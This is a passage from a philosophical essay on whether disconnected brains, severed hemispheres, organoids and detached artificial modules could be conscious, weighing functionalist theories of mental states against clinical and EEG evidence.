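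Fulminant Guillain–Barré syndrome comes closest to Massimini's imagined patient. In the early stages, patients are clearly conscious and communicate with their remaining movements. Many describe vivid dreams and intense hallucinations. The paralysis then spreads to every muscle, and even the reflexes of the head and face can disappear, so the condition may look like brain death. But scans show no change in the brain, and the few available EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, look either like normal wakefulness or slightly slower. The strict definition implies that these patients lose consciousness with their last movement. The brains of some patients respond to sounds and spoken commands during the paralysis, which is evidence against that implication, but these responses also show that the patients were not completely isolated. Some who recover recall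 a vivid but altered consciousness, while many are confused or remember little.

Bayne and colleagues also mention a conscious patient in whom a combination of conditions had blocked sight, hearing, touch and movement. They list this case, like the Guillain–Barré cases, among the reversible disconnections.

All the reports come from people who regained their connection to the world or had not yet lost it. Someone who accepts the strict definition could therefore say that the patients had no experiences at the time and formed false memories as they recovered. This is hard to believe of the Guillain–Barré patients, because doctors recorded wakeful brain activity and responses to commands during the paralysis.

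The reports are weaker evidence against a functionalist who requires only a capacity for inputs and outputs. Everyone who has reported an experience from a disconnected state had a brain that could still reconnect with its environment, and perhaps this capacity was necessary for the experience. No report could rule this out, since a system that can never reconnect can never report anything. The reports therefore refute the strict definition without establishing premise 4 for permanent isolation. To establish it, researchers have to reason from the similarity between isolated brains and the brains of people who later reported experiences. They might use a measure such as the perturbational complexity index, which measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, but they have validated such measures partly on the same delayed reports.

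### Recordings from isolated cortex

The best evidence from permanently isolated human cortex is discouraging for premise 4. Colombo and colleagues, who found slow waves in the disconnected cortex of ten children, compared the children's waking EEG recordings from before and after surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers measured how steeply the signal's power falls from low to high frequencies, a measure that distinguishes conscious from unconscious states even in ketamine dreaming and locked-in syndrome. After surgery, the fall became steeper in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the values there were typical of deep sleep, while those on the other side of the brain were typical of wakefulness. Colombo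 and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced.

Slow waves don't rule out consciousness, as Colombo and colleagues acknowledge. They occur, for example, in conscious people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition. In these children, the healthy hemisphere had also lost its connections to the other one, but its activity did not slow significantly, so Colombo and colleagues attribute the slowing mainly to the loss of arousing signals from structures beneath the cortex. Because whole brains keep those structures, the result is much weaker evidence about them than about hemispheres. Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* reports that disconnected brains probably sink into "a strange form of deep sleep", but Colombo and colleagues recorded only from parts of brains.

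Bayne and colleagues distinguish two ways in which consciousness might depend on these deeper structures. The structures might merely cause the cortex to enter a conscious state, much as lightning can start a forest fire that a cigarette could also have started. In that case, electrical or chemical stimulation might replace them and make an isolated hemisphere conscious. Or their activity might be part of the physical basis of consciousness, in which case a disconnected hemisphere could not be an island of awareness, but an isolated whole brain still could.

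Brain scans are harder to interpret. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children whose isolated hemispheres had reduced blood flow but kept much of their network organisation. A classifier matched the hemispheres' activity to that of patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight and intermittent signs of awareness. Bauer and colleagues, who found default-mode activity in isolated hemispheres, scanned 26 patients but could analyse the isolated side in only eight. Connections within the default-mode network looked normal, but the network's usual opposition to other regions was weaker. They infer that any consciousness in the isolated hemisphere would probably be reduced.

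Bauer and colleagues treat activity in the default mode network as necessary for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this activity reliably indicates whether someone is conscious. The network can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences and persist under general anaesthesia.

### Denying that islands are possible

Some philosophers reject premise 4 because they think consciousness essentially involves the body and the world. Alva Noë holds that to perceive is to explore one's surroundings, using a practical knowledge of how things will look, sound or feel different as one moves. Scientific American's *MIND Reviews* quotes his claim that "consciousness does not happen in the brain", but adds that he doesn't consider the brain irrelevant. In an interview excerpted by Tricycle, he compares the brain to a car's engine, which is necessary for driving even though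 driving doesn't happen inside it. On this view, an isolated brain could be active but would not be conscious.

Dreams are a difficulty for Noë's view, since a dreamer isn't exploring the world. Noë replies, according to Closer to Truth, that dreams have less detail and density than waking life, and that some waking experiences cannot occur in dreams. Even if he is right, this supports only the claim that some experiences require interaction with the world. Premise 4 could still be true, because it requires only one kind of experience that doesn't.

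Block objects that Noë confuses what causes an experience with what constitutes it. We may need a body to get the brain into a certain state, but if that state came about in some other way, the experience would occur too. In Block's example, a brain in the right state forms by chance from drifting particles. Thompson and Cosmelli doubt that loose neurons could hold together long enough to have an experience, and they see nothing in biology to suggest that such a brain would have one.

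Thompson and Cosmelli argue that anyone who tried to build a brain in a vat would end up giving the brain a body. The brain needs a supply of blood, or something like it, that changes from moment to moment as different regions become active. Because the brain generates this activity itself, an outside operator couldn't simply control the supply. The brain would have to regulate the apparatus that kept it alive. To give the brain ordinary visual experience, engineers would also have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in exact coordination with the brain's commands to move its eyes. Since no computer could calculate or store all the possible patterns, Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain would need real sense organs and limbs, though these could be synthetic, and that it would then have a body and belong to an agent in the world.

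But the case for sense organs and limbs applies only to a brain that is meant to experience a changing environment as we do. An island of awareness doesn't need such experiences, so its builders could leave out everything except the life support. Thompson and Cosmelli define a body as a system that both sustains itself and controls its own sensory and motor contact with the world, so life support alone would not count as a body. They also leave open whether some form of consciousness could occur if the signals from the substitute body only roughly matched those a brain normally receives. Their argument makes it doubtful that a brain in a vat could have a life just like yours, but it doesn't rule out that such a brain could feel dread or dream of a colour.

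Thompson and Cosmelli also have an argument about what makes a creature conscious at all, rather than conscious of a particular thing. An experiment that compares seeing a face with seeing a house uses people who are already awake, so it can't explain why they are conscious in the first place. Being conscious at all seems to depend on structures beneath the cortex that help regulate the body and interact constantly with its hormones and immune system. The sleep-like activity in disconnected hemispheres fits their claim that these structures matter, but it doesn't show that the rest of the body is necessary too. Paralysed patients don't refute Thompson and Cosmelli, because such patients still have living bodies, however little they can move.

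Thompson and Cosmelli also compare an isolated brain to a stomach outside the body. Even if the stomach went through all its usual states, it would not be digesting anything, and likewise, they argue, the brain would not be experiencing anything. The comparison works well for perception, because nobody can see a tree that isn't there, whatever is happening in her visual cortex. But a stomach can contract when there is nothing to digest, and seeming to see a tree may be more like contraction than digestion. The comparison therefore persuades only those who already think that experience is a relation to the world.

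### Could functionalists accept that islands are unconscious?

A functionalist can also deny premise 4 without adopting a theory of embodiment. She can say that isolated systems are not conscious because the definition of consciousness includes inputs and outputs, and they have neither. If the intuition that they could be conscious conflicts with an otherwise successful theory, she may prefer to give up the intuition.

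Her conclusion is easier to accept for some systems than for others. It is easy to deny that today's cerebral organoids are conscious, since few people think they are, and Seth told Farrow that he considers it unlikely. For disconnected hemispheres, the EEG results support her conclusion but not her reason for it, because the slow waves most likely occur because the cortex has lost its arousing signals. If stimulation restored wakeful activity in an isolated hemisphere, she would still have to call it unconscious.

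A whole brain kept alive outside the skull would be a harder case for a functionalist who defines consciousness as requiring inputs and outputs. Bayne and colleagues ask whether such a brain could show activity as complex as that of a conscious person. If it did, and the measurements matched those from people who later described vivid ketamine dreams, she would have to accept the measurements as evidence of consciousness in those people but dismiss them in the isolated brain, because her definition rules out consciousness there whatever the results.

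Wrongly denying that organoids or isolated brains are conscious could also do serious harm. Seth warns that even a tiny chance of creating large numbers of organoids that suffer deserves to be taken very seriously. This risk is a reason not to rule out their suffering by definition alone, though it isn't evidence that they are conscious.

The hardest case for the functionalist is a hypothetical pair of patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome who lose all sensation and movement, and whose brains are in exactly the same states for several weeks. One patient's nerves then heal, and she describes the terrifying dreams she had while paralysed. The other's nerves are beyond repair, and he dies without recovering. A functionalist who says that both were unconscious has to reject the first patient's testimony. One who says that only the first was conscious has to accept that whether someone has a nightmare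 can depend on whether the nerves outside their brain are able to heal.

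## Roles a state may keep after disconnection

A functionalist who believes that both Guillain–Barré patients had nightmares can leave inputs and outputs in her definition and say that a state keeps its role while the body is paralysed. But she then has to explain what this role is, since the state isn't causing any behaviour. She might appeal to what the state would do if someone restored the patient's connections, to what it does in healthy people, or to what evolution or learning selected it to do.

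### What a state would do if reconnected

Armstrong required only that a mental state be apt to cause behaviour, not that it actually cause any. Aptness is a disposition, like the solubility of a sugar cube, which the cube has even if nobody ever puts it in water. The simplest account of dispositions uses a conditional: the cube is soluble if and only if it would dissolve when put in water.

But a thing can keep a disposition even when the matching conditional is false. Mark Johnston's example is a glass packed so well that it wouldn't break if dropped. The glass is still fragile, and philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility. Sleep works in much the same way. A dream of running away doesn't make the sleeper run, because the brainstem inhibits her motor neurons. In REM sleep behaviour disorder this inhibition fails, and people kick, punch and shout in ways that often match the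 dreams they report. Dream states therefore seem disposed to cause behaviour in people without the disorder too, although inhibition usually blocks it.

Cutting a nerve is less like packing a glass, because some dispositions depend on things outside the object that has them. Jennifer McKitrick's example of such an extrinsic disposition is a key's power to open a particular door. If the owner changes the lock, the key loses this power although the key itself hasn't changed. A brain state's power to pull a hand away from a flame seems similar. It depends on the nerves that run to the arm, so cutting them removes the power even if the brain stays the same. But the key could still open any lock of the old pattern, because that power depends only on its shape. Likewise, an isolated brain could still move any body wired like the one it used to have. A functionalist who wants to say that isolated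 brains keep their mental states should mean this second kind of power when she calls a state "apt".

The phrase "if reconnected" does not specify how much repair is allowed. Waking a sleeper requires none, and a patient on ketamine needs only time. Pelczar describes a way to reconnect a whole brain in a vat. Every nerve that the surgeons cut has one end on the brain and one on the body. Engineers attach a radio device to each end and link the devices in pairs, so that signals pass between brain and body as they did before. The devices carry signals but do none of the brain's work. This suggests the rule that a repair may carry signals between matching ends but may not process them. Under this rule, the two Guillain–Barré patients get the same verdict, because a nerve's ability to heal does not affect what the brain would do with a working replacement.

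The rule is harder to apply to a disconnected hemisphere. A full repair would restore both its path to the muscles and the arousing signals from beneath the cortex. The hemisphere might then move the opposite hand, but only because the repair had put it into a new state. C. B. Martin described a similar case, in which a device he called an electro-fink makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead now. To find out what a hemisphere's present state is apt to do, we have to imagine reconnecting the hemisphere while its slow waves continue unchanged. They would probably cause no more behaviour than the slow waves of deep sleep do. The answer could be different if electrical stimulation had already restored wakeful activity.

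An organoid has no matching ends to join. Engineers could connect one to a loudspeaker, a wheelchair or an artificial hand, and their choice would largely determine what the organoid's activity caused. The more a repair supplies, the less we can learn about the tissue from the resulting behaviour. If a repair could supply anything at all, even a single neuron would be apt to cause wincing, because someone could build the rest of an animal around it.

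### The same brain in a differently wired body

Pelczar calls Armstrong's theory black-box functionalism. On this theory, a belief, for example, is a state with the power to sustain the bodily dispositions that we normally take as evidence of that belief. He distinguishes it from neo-behaviourist functionalism, which requires the state actually to sustain those dispositions, and from Lewisian functionalism, which requires the state to be of a type that sustains them in normal members of the subject's population. Paralysis doesn't deprive a brain of its powers, so a paralysed patient can still have beliefs on black-box functionalism, though Pelczar objects that the theory attributes far too many to her.

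Pelczar's example is Joe, a sane man whose body has the dispositions of a sane person. Surgeons disconnect Joe's brain from his body, then reconnect it with the nerves arranged differently, so that his body now has the dispositions of an insane person. Pelczar thinks Joe is still sane, since he was sane before the surgery and nothing relevant in his brain has changed. But his brain now sustains these new dispositions, so it must have had the power to do so all along. If this power were enough for insanity, Joe would have been insane before the surgery, and so would everyone else whose nerves a surgeon could rearrange in the same way. Any brain has the power to sustain countless sets of dispositions that it never will, and black-box functionalism implies that the person has the mental states that go with every one of them.

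The objection is especially damaging for isolated brains. Suppose that the activity that makes a person wince would make her laugh if her nerves were connected differently. While she is healthy, a functionalist can at least point out that her actual nerves produce the wince. Once her brain is in a vat, it no longer has those nerves. Its state could equally produce a wince or a laugh, depending on how nerves were attached, so the definition doesn't determine whether the brain is in pain or amused.

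A defender of Armstrong can answer that Joe's surgeons broke the rule about matching ends. The powers that count are those a brain would show if each nerve led where it should, and Joe's brain never had the power to sustain insane-looking dispositions through correctly connected nerves. The rule therefore lets an isolated brain keep one set of dispositions and not all the others. In Joe's case, two ends match because they used to belong to a single nerve, which is a fact about his past. We might also say that they match because fibres from that part of the brain reach the hand in most people, which is a fact about his species. Armstrong himself needed some such standard. His analysis of purpose refers to a brain state's effects "in normal circumstances", and Pelczar sees this as a precursor of Lewis's theory.

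### What the state does in normal members of the kind

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis argued that a theory of pain should allow for both a madman and a Martian. The madman is a human being whose pain has unusual causes and effects. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no inclination to prevent the pain. A theory that requires pain to play its usual role in the individual leaves him out. The Martian reacts to injury much as we do, but he has no C-fibres. His pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet, so a theory that identifies pain with human physiology excludes him.

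Lewis's solution has two parts, which Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets out as follows:

- A state S counts as pain for a population P if and only if it has the causes and effects that make up the pain role in nearly every case where a member of P is in it.
- An individual X is in pain if and only if X is in a state that is pain for the appropriate population.

The madman is in pain because the firing of C-fibres plays the pain role in other humans, even though it doesn't play that role in him. A paralysed patient or a human brain in a vat is a member of the species whose pain has even fewer of the usual causes and effects than the madman's.

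This works only if the state that plays the role in normal people can still occur in what remains after disconnection. Philosophers use C-fibres as a stand-in for whatever that state turns out to be, but actual C-fibres run from the skin and internal organs towards the spinal cord, so a brain in a vat has none. If their firing were part of human pain, no isolated brain could be in pain. If human pain were a pattern of activity across the cortex and thalamus, a whole brain could still have it, but a hemisphere cut off from the thalamus could not. Such a hemisphere could be in pain only if the pattern could occur within half a cortex, and the slow waves that Colombo and colleagues recorded make it unlikely that any such pattern occurs there now.

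According to Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, part of pain's role is to cause the judgement that one is in pain and to enable one to recognise pain later. An isolated brain might keep these effects, since neither requires a muscle, but on the population account it can be in pain without them. Lewis also meant the account to cover how pain feels. "Pain is a feeling," he writes at the end of the original paper, so a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of what it is like to be in that state. On the population account, how a patient feels can therefore depend on other people.

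*David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) shows how odd this is. Suppose a madman is in a state that plays the pain role in most people but the hunger role in him. Lewis's theory implies that he is in pain. If he killed everyone who wasn't mad, he would no longer be an exception in his population, and his pain would become hunger without any change in his brain. Isolation produces a similar result. If surgeons disconnected one human brain, its states could still count as pains because of the role those states play in everyone else. But if they then disconnected nearly every brain, no state would play the pain role in most people, and all the isolated brains would stop being in pain at about the same time.

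A comment on Schwitzgebel's post suggests that the population we compare someone with can be extinct, so that killing people would not relieve anyone's pain. Schwitzgebel replies that pain would then depend on the distant past, even if that past had left no trace in the sufferer's brain.

### Choosing the population

Lewis gave four criteria for deciding which population is appropriate:

1. P is the human population (because "pain" is our word).
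2. X is a member of P.
3. X is not exceptional in P.
4. P is a natural kind, such as a species.

Lewis didn't say exactly how to weigh the criteria. Alward takes him to give them roughly equal weight, so that the relevant population is the one that meets the most criteria. Alward argues that this goes wrong for a mad Martian, whose foot cavities inflate for unusual reasons and with unusual effects. Lewis wanted to say that this creature is in pain when they inflate. But Martians meet criteria 2 and 4, humans meet 1 and 4, and mad Martians meet 2 and 3, so no population meets more criteria than the others.

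We could give criteria 1 and 3 less weight than the others, but Alward finds that no ranking of these two against each other works in every case. The human madman might belong to a larger biological genus in which C-fibre firing normally does what it does in him. That genus would meet 2, 3 and 4, while humans meet 1, 2 and 4, so we can compare him with other humans only if 1 outweighs 3. An intelligent robot belongs to a population of similarly designed robots, which meets 2 and 3 but isn't a natural kind, while humans meet 1 and 4. Comparing the robot with other robots therefore requires 3 to outweigh 1.

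The same counting gives strange results for an organoid grown from human stem cells. If the organoid is a member of the human population, that population meets 1, 2 and 4, and the organoid would be in pain if its tissue entered the state that plays the pain role in us. But it is hard to believe that a few millimetres of tissue is a human being. If it isn't, the human population meets only 1 and 4, which ties it with the population of organoids. That population meets 2 and 3, because organoids ordinarily lack senses. No state plays the pain role in organoids, so if theirs is the relevant population, the organoid could not be in pain. Whether it can suffer would depend on how we classify it and how we break the tie, and neither seems to have much to do with suffering.

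A unique artificial system has no others of its kind to compare it with. Suppose engineers build one machine of a new design, run it without attaching its sensors or motors, and never build another. The commenter on Schwitzgebel's post who suggested extinct populations also imagines a manufacturer that designs a new model of car, builds a prototype without seat belts and then goes bankrupt. The prototype is an unusual example of its model, even though it is the only one ever made. The machine could be an unusual example of its design in the same way, and its states might have the roles they would have had in a finished version. This is a sensible view of machines, but it bases the roles on the designers' plans instead of a population, so it doesn't work for something that nobody designed.

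Pelczar imagines that, by an enormously unlikely accident, atoms come together to form a person who is completely paralysed and whose brain is exactly like yours. He takes this person to be the only member of his population. None of the person's brain states sustains any bodily dispositions, so none of them normally does so in the population, and Lewis's theory implies that he has no beliefs or desires. Neo-behaviourist functionalism has the same implausible consequence for ordinary paralysed patients. Pelczar argues that if we can accept this consequence for the accidental person, it is hard to see why we should object to it for the patients.

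Lewis might deny that the paralysed duplicate is alone. If being physically exactly like you made him human, the human population would meet criteria 1, 2 and 4, and he would share at least those of your beliefs that don't depend on your past. But we don't usually classify animals by resemblance alone. Another comment on Schwitzgebel's post points out that a bear born to grizzly parents isn't a polar bear, even if a mutation has given it exactly a polar bear's constitution. Pelczar could also set his example in a universe that contains nobody else.

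Looking at other members of the kind doesn't always settle which role a state has, either. Pelczar imagines a species in which the brain state that acts as a belief in half the members acts as a desire in the other half. Genes determine which half an individual belongs to, and children don't always belong to the same half as their parents. No state normally plays the belief role in this species, so nobody in it has beliefs, or, as Lewis would put it, there is no determinate fact about whether they do. *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that the indeterminacy spreads much further. One person makes little difference to the statistics of a large population, so for each person and any coherent set of mental states, there is likely to be a best-fitting interpretation on which she has that set. If this is right, a Lewisian could interpret an isolated brain as feeling almost anything, but could do the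 same for anyone who is still connected.

### What evolution or learning selected a state to do

Teleological functionalists define a mental state by its role, and they take that role to be what the state is *for*, whether or not it can do it. In the same sense, a heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood. Ruth Millikan developed the best-known account of such functions in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, the proper function of a thing is whatever its ancestors did that helps to explain why things of that kind still exist. A thing can have a proper function that it never performs. Sperm are for fertilising eggs, for example, even though most never do.

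Fred Dretske extended the idea to learning. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone. Some state of its brain indicates the tone, and training gives that state control over the rat's movements because of what it indicates. From then on, the state's function is to indicate the tone. Lycan, who proposed adding purposes to functionalist definitions, thought of a person as a hierarchy of subsystems, each with a job to do for the larger system it belongs to.

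Inputs and outputs remain part of a state's role on this approach because, Pelczar argues, natural selection favours the genes that build brains mainly for the behaviour those brains produce, apart from automatic processes such as breathing. The wiring between the senses and the muscles matters mostly because it supports behaviour. A state might therefore have the function of making an animal withdraw from injury, and it would keep this function in a brain that could no longer cause withdrawal.

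Several of the earlier difficulties then disappear. Joe's brain states keep their functions when the surgeons rearrange his nerves, so he remains sane. Two nerve ends match if evolution and development produced the nerve that joined them. Nobody can relieve his pain by killing other people, because their deaths don't change his ancestry. If a child's brain had never formed working connections with her senses or muscles, its states could still have the functions that evolution gave to human brains.

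The standard test for theories of this kind is the swampman, from Donald Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica leaves the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends and seems to write articles on philosophy. Davidson argued that it doesn't recognise anybody, because it has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by its words, because it never learned them. Teleological functionalism has the broader implication that none of the replica's states has a function at first, because they have no history of selection or learning. Strictly speaking, even the organ that moves its blood is not a heart, although it looks like one.

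If the swampman lives long enough, his states may acquire functions through learning. The same could be true of the woman in Block's example, whose grandparents formed by chance in a swamp, since she has spent a lifetime learning. But the swampman has learned nothing when he burns his hand on the smouldering tree, so learning leaves open whether he could feel the burn.

Millikan accepted that an accidental double would have no beliefs or desires. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske went further and accepted that it would have no experiences either. He compared the double to a copy of his car that forms by chance in a junkyard. The copy has a needle where the fuel gauge would be, but nobody put it there to show the fuel level, so it wouldn't be broken if it never moved. We want to call it a fuel gauge because it looks like one, and perhaps we attribute feelings to the double for a similar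 reason.

The comparison is more convincing for beliefs than for pain. Whether a thought is about a particular friend could easily depend on whether the thinker has met her. It is much harder to believe that a burn hurts one man and not his exact double because of what happened to the first man's ancestors. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's post accepts such consequences. Two creatures with different histories might pass through the same physical state, and the commenter thinks we overrate their similarity when we consider only that instant. This is a fair point about an instant, but the commenter would also accept the difference if the two stayed in identical states for longer, and then the short time frame can't explain our sense that they are alike.

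Schwitzgebel describes the general problem as a trilemma for materialists, who must deny that the madman could be in pain, deny that the Martian could be, or accept that pain depends on facts outside the person who feels it. Lewis's theory and teleological functionalism both make pain depend on such outside facts, but they differ over the swampman. Even if he is alone in his population, his states play their usual roles in him as he walks about, so Lewis can say that he has pains and beliefs. If he were paralysed, he would be in the position of Pelczar's duplicate and would have neither. On the teleological account he has neither, whether or not he is paralysed, because they require a past that he lacks.

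A teleological functionalist can say more about an organoid, because its cells descend from those of a human donor. Its neurons are plausibly for transmitting signals, even in a dish. But it doesn't follow that any state of the whole organoid is for registering injury, since nobody has selected organoids for doing that. If an organoid happened to grow a circuit just like one that registers injury in us, we could say that the circuit had inherited its function from the donor's genes, or that only circuits that develop as parts of a body have that function. Millikan's definition doesn't obviously favour either answer.

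An artificial module can get its functions from training. Suppose that engineers train a network to steer a robot away from heat, adjusting the network's settings whenever the robot gets too close. One internal state comes to indicate heat, and training gives it control over the motors for that reason. If the engineers remove the module and run it alone, the state still has the function of indicating heat. A second module that got the same settings from a random number generator could go through exactly the same states, but none of them would have that function. A deliberate copy of the trained module would be a third case, since its settings would exist because of what the original's settings did.

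### Verdicts on six cases

In the table, a state "keeps" its role if, under the reply, it can still count as pain, or as whatever else it would be in a connected system. A state can keep its role without occurring in the isolated system. The lone duplicate is the person who forms by accident and is completely paralysed, and the verdicts are based on the assumption that he isn't human. The reconnection column covers only repairs that carry signals between matching ends.

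| Case | What the state would do if reconnected | What it does in normal members of the kind | What evolution or training selected it to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Keeps its role. Sleep only masks the disposition. | Keeps its role, if the same state plays it in people who are awake. | Keeps its role. Sleep doesn't change what a state is for. |
| Total paralytic | Keeps its role. New nerves would carry the same signals to the same muscles. | Keeps its role. The state plays it in healthy people. | Keeps its role. A state can have a function it cannot perform. |
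| Severed hemisphere | Probably loses its role. Slow waves would cause little behaviour, and a full repair would replace them with another state. | Keeps its role, if the state that plays it in healthy people fits inside one hemisphere. | Keeps its role. Evolution and years of learning came before the operation. |
| Organoid | Has no definite role. There are no matching ends to join. | Unclear. It depends on whether the organoid counts as human. | Unclear. Its cells inherit functions, but the whole may have none. |
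| Lone duplicate | Keeps its role, if something other than history or species makes his nerve ends match. | Has no role. The state plays none in him, and there is nobody else. | Has no role. Nothing selected it. |
| Detached trained module | Keeps its role. Engineers can plug it back into the same sockets. | Keeps its role while most copies are still connected, if a product line counts as a population. | Keeps its role. Training gave the state its function. |

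## Redrawing the boundary, or doing without it

A functionalist who appeals to reconnection, other members of the species or evolution has to look beyond the isolated brain as it is now. She can also try to find the functional role within the brain itself. She can keep inputs and outputs in the definition but place them at the edge of the brain, where they can survive the loss of the body, or she can drop them and define mental states by their causal relations to one another.

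### Inputs and outputs without a body

Pelczar divides a brain into three parts. The input surface is the set of neurons that the world outside the brain directly influences, and the output surface is the set of neurons that directly influence it. Everything between them is internal wiring. The surfaces normally exchange signals with a body, but Pelczar argues that they could exist without a body. He compares them to a radio's antenna, which would still be there if nothing ever sent or received a signal.

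He then picks out what he calls a brain's perimetric properties. These are the states of the two surfaces at various times, together with the ways in which the output surface is disposed to respond to the input surface. Each disposition corresponds to a conditional: if the input surface were now in state Sᵢ, the output surface would be in state Sₒ a moment later, provided the brain survived. Pelczar prefers to express this as a probability:

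Pr(output surface in Sₒ a moment from now | the brain survives and its input surface is now in Sᵢ) = x

where x is suitably high. Activity elsewhere in the brain also affects the sensory neurons, so Sᵢ covers only the part of their state that comes from outside. Pelczar regards perimetric properties as intrinsic, meaning that a brain could have them even if nothing else existed.

According to perimetric functionalism, to have a belief or desire is to have certain perimetric properties. A brain in a vat that is exactly like yours therefore shares all your beliefs. So does the paralysed duplicate who forms by accident and belongs to no species. Joe stays sane when the surgeons rearrange his nerves, because they change nothing in his brain. None of these conclusions depends on a population or a history.

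But it also implies that the wiring matters only through its effect on the surfaces. Pelczar illustrates this with Blockhead, from a thought experiment by Block. A computer replaces your brain and controls your body by radio, using an enormous collection of spreadsheets. For every pattern of signals from the sense organs, the open sheet lists the signals to send to the muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. Your body behaves exactly as it would have with your brain. Nobody could build this machine, because it would need more resources than the universe contains. Most functionalists think it would have no mind, but Pelczar thinks it would have a mind just like yours.

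### Belief and experience

Pelczar first argues for the theory of belief. He claims that our cognitive features are those primarily responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of a mind. The features primarily responsible for that behaviour, he argues, are the brain's input-output properties, since the wiring affects the body only through them. He concludes that our cognitive features are input-output properties. A critic can reply that beliefs are states of the wiring that support these properties. Pelczar concedes that his argument alone doesn't rule this out, but challenges the critic to say what the wiring contributes. He rejects several answers, including efficiency and the ability to adapt.

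The argument starts from brains that control bodies, but an isolated brain isn't responsible for any behaviour. Pelczar can still attribute beliefs to it because he claims that believing, for example, that voles are mammals is the same thing as having a certain perimetric property. If so, any brain with that property has the belief, whether or not the belief affects anything outside the brain.

He makes a weaker claim about experience, that the laws of nature tie it to perimetric properties. He doesn't identify a sensation of red with a perimetric property, because he doubts that it is a physical property of any kind. In a world with different laws, your double in a vat might share all your beliefs but feel nothing.

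To support the weaker claim, Pelczar adapts an argument by Chalmers. Blocky's brain is just like yours, except that his visual cortex is replaced by a spreadsheet program with the same inputs and outputs. Suppose that Blocky sees different colours from you, or none. Suppose also that a switch can exchange his program for your visual cortex. Each flip would change his colour experience dramatically but leave his perimetric properties as they were. On Pelczar's theory of belief, Blocky's beliefs would stay the same too, so he would go on believing that his colour experience hadn't changed. Pelczar thinks that, given the laws of nature, a sane and sober person couldn't miss such a change. He concludes that Blocky sees the same colours as you even with the program in place.

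Anyone who rejects the theory of belief need not accept this argument's conclusion. If a belief about one's colours is partly a state of the visual cortex, flipping the switch may change the belief too, even though Blocky would keep saying the same things. The claim about experience is weaker than the claim about belief, but Pelczar needs the claim about belief to defend it.

Another example shows how little the wiring matters on this theory. In it, a region of your brain is in one state when you believe a certain proposition and another when you disbelieve it. A surgeon switches the region from the disbelief state to the belief state, and at the same time alters its connections so that the switch has no effect on the rest of the brain. Pelczar holds that you still disbelieve the proposition. If introspection suggested otherwise, it would be like a dashboard temperature gauge whose sensor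 had come loose from the engine. An isolated brain could likewise contain a lot of activity that is irrelevant to its beliefs, if that activity could never affect the output neurons.

### Idle surfaces and missing ones

Suppose that a whole brain in a vat receives no signals. Its sensory neurons are intact but idle, so its input never varies, but its dispositions still can. A brain dreaming of a tiger would presumably respond to a burst of signals on the auditory nerve differently from a brain dreaming of a tune, so the two would have different perimetric properties even if no burst ever came. Neurons in the output surface may also fire with no muscles to move. Under perimetric functionalism, experiences in an idle system can therefore differ, but only if there is a difference in what the output neurons do or would do. Pelczar has to count two dreams as the same if they could never lead to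 different responses.

It is harder to say which neurons make up the surfaces of an idle brain. Pelczar counts a neuron as an input only if the surroundings affect it in a way that depends on its belonging to a brain, and nothing affects an idle brain in that way. Comparing the brain to an unused antenna doesn't solve the problem. The antenna is still an antenna either because someone made it to receive signals or because it would respond to them. The first reason depends on history, which Pelczar wants to do without. The second would count too many neurons as inputs, because almost any neuron would respond to an electrode.

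If a brain is an exact double of yours, we can use yours to identify its input surface, which consists of the neurons that correspond to the ones your nerves reach. Pelczar also says that an isolated brain has mental states similar to those of a connected brain if their perimetric properties are similar enough. The activity of the surfaces may then be intrinsic to the isolated brain, but we classify it as input and output by comparison with a brain that has a body. Pelczar acknowledges that if we found an abandoned spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, unlike any we knew, we might have good reason to think that they had minds but no way of telling what they thought.

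Much of a disconnected hemisphere's edge used to exchange signals with the other hemisphere and the thalamus, so treating that edge as a surface requires that surfaces can lie inside a brain. Pelczar accepts that they can. In one of his examples, your brain receives all its signals from one device and sends all its signals to another, and the devices connect it to a body just like Jackie Chan's. The outer faces of the two devices have the same perimetric properties as Chan's brain. Pelczar concludes that there are two thinkers. One has your beliefs, including false ones about the body it seems to have, and the other has Chan's beliefs and uses your brain as its wiring. If he is right, a hemisphere can have surfaces of its own, but during slow waves its dispositions would probably not resemble those of anyone who is awake or dreaming.

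Other systems may have no surfaces. An organoid might consist only of neurons connected to one another, and an engineer could remove an artificial network's input and output layers and leave the middle layers running. Perimetric functionalism identifies beliefs with properties that such systems lack, so it implies that they have no beliefs.

Input-output functionalists hold that systems with identical input-output properties have identical mental properties, if they have any. Systems without surfaces, including stones, all have the same input-output properties, namely none. If the principle covers every such system, an organoid without surfaces is conscious only if a stone is. Pelczar could restrict the principle to systems with surfaces, the only ones his argument about Blocky covers, but then it would not imply anything about whether the organoid is conscious.

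### Causal topology

A functionalist who thinks that Blockhead has no mind must hold that a system's internal organization matters. If it matters enough, her theory may not require inputs or outputs. Chalmers describes this organization by listing the system's components, the states each can be in, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the present states of the others and on any inputs, and the rules for outputs. He calls the pattern of interaction among the components the system's causal topology, which does not depend on what the components are made of.

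In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argues that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have qualitatively identical experiences. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. In one argument for it, he imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same jobs. If she had no experience at the end, either a single replacement abolished it or it faded gradually while she went on sincerely judging that the colours she saw were as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible.

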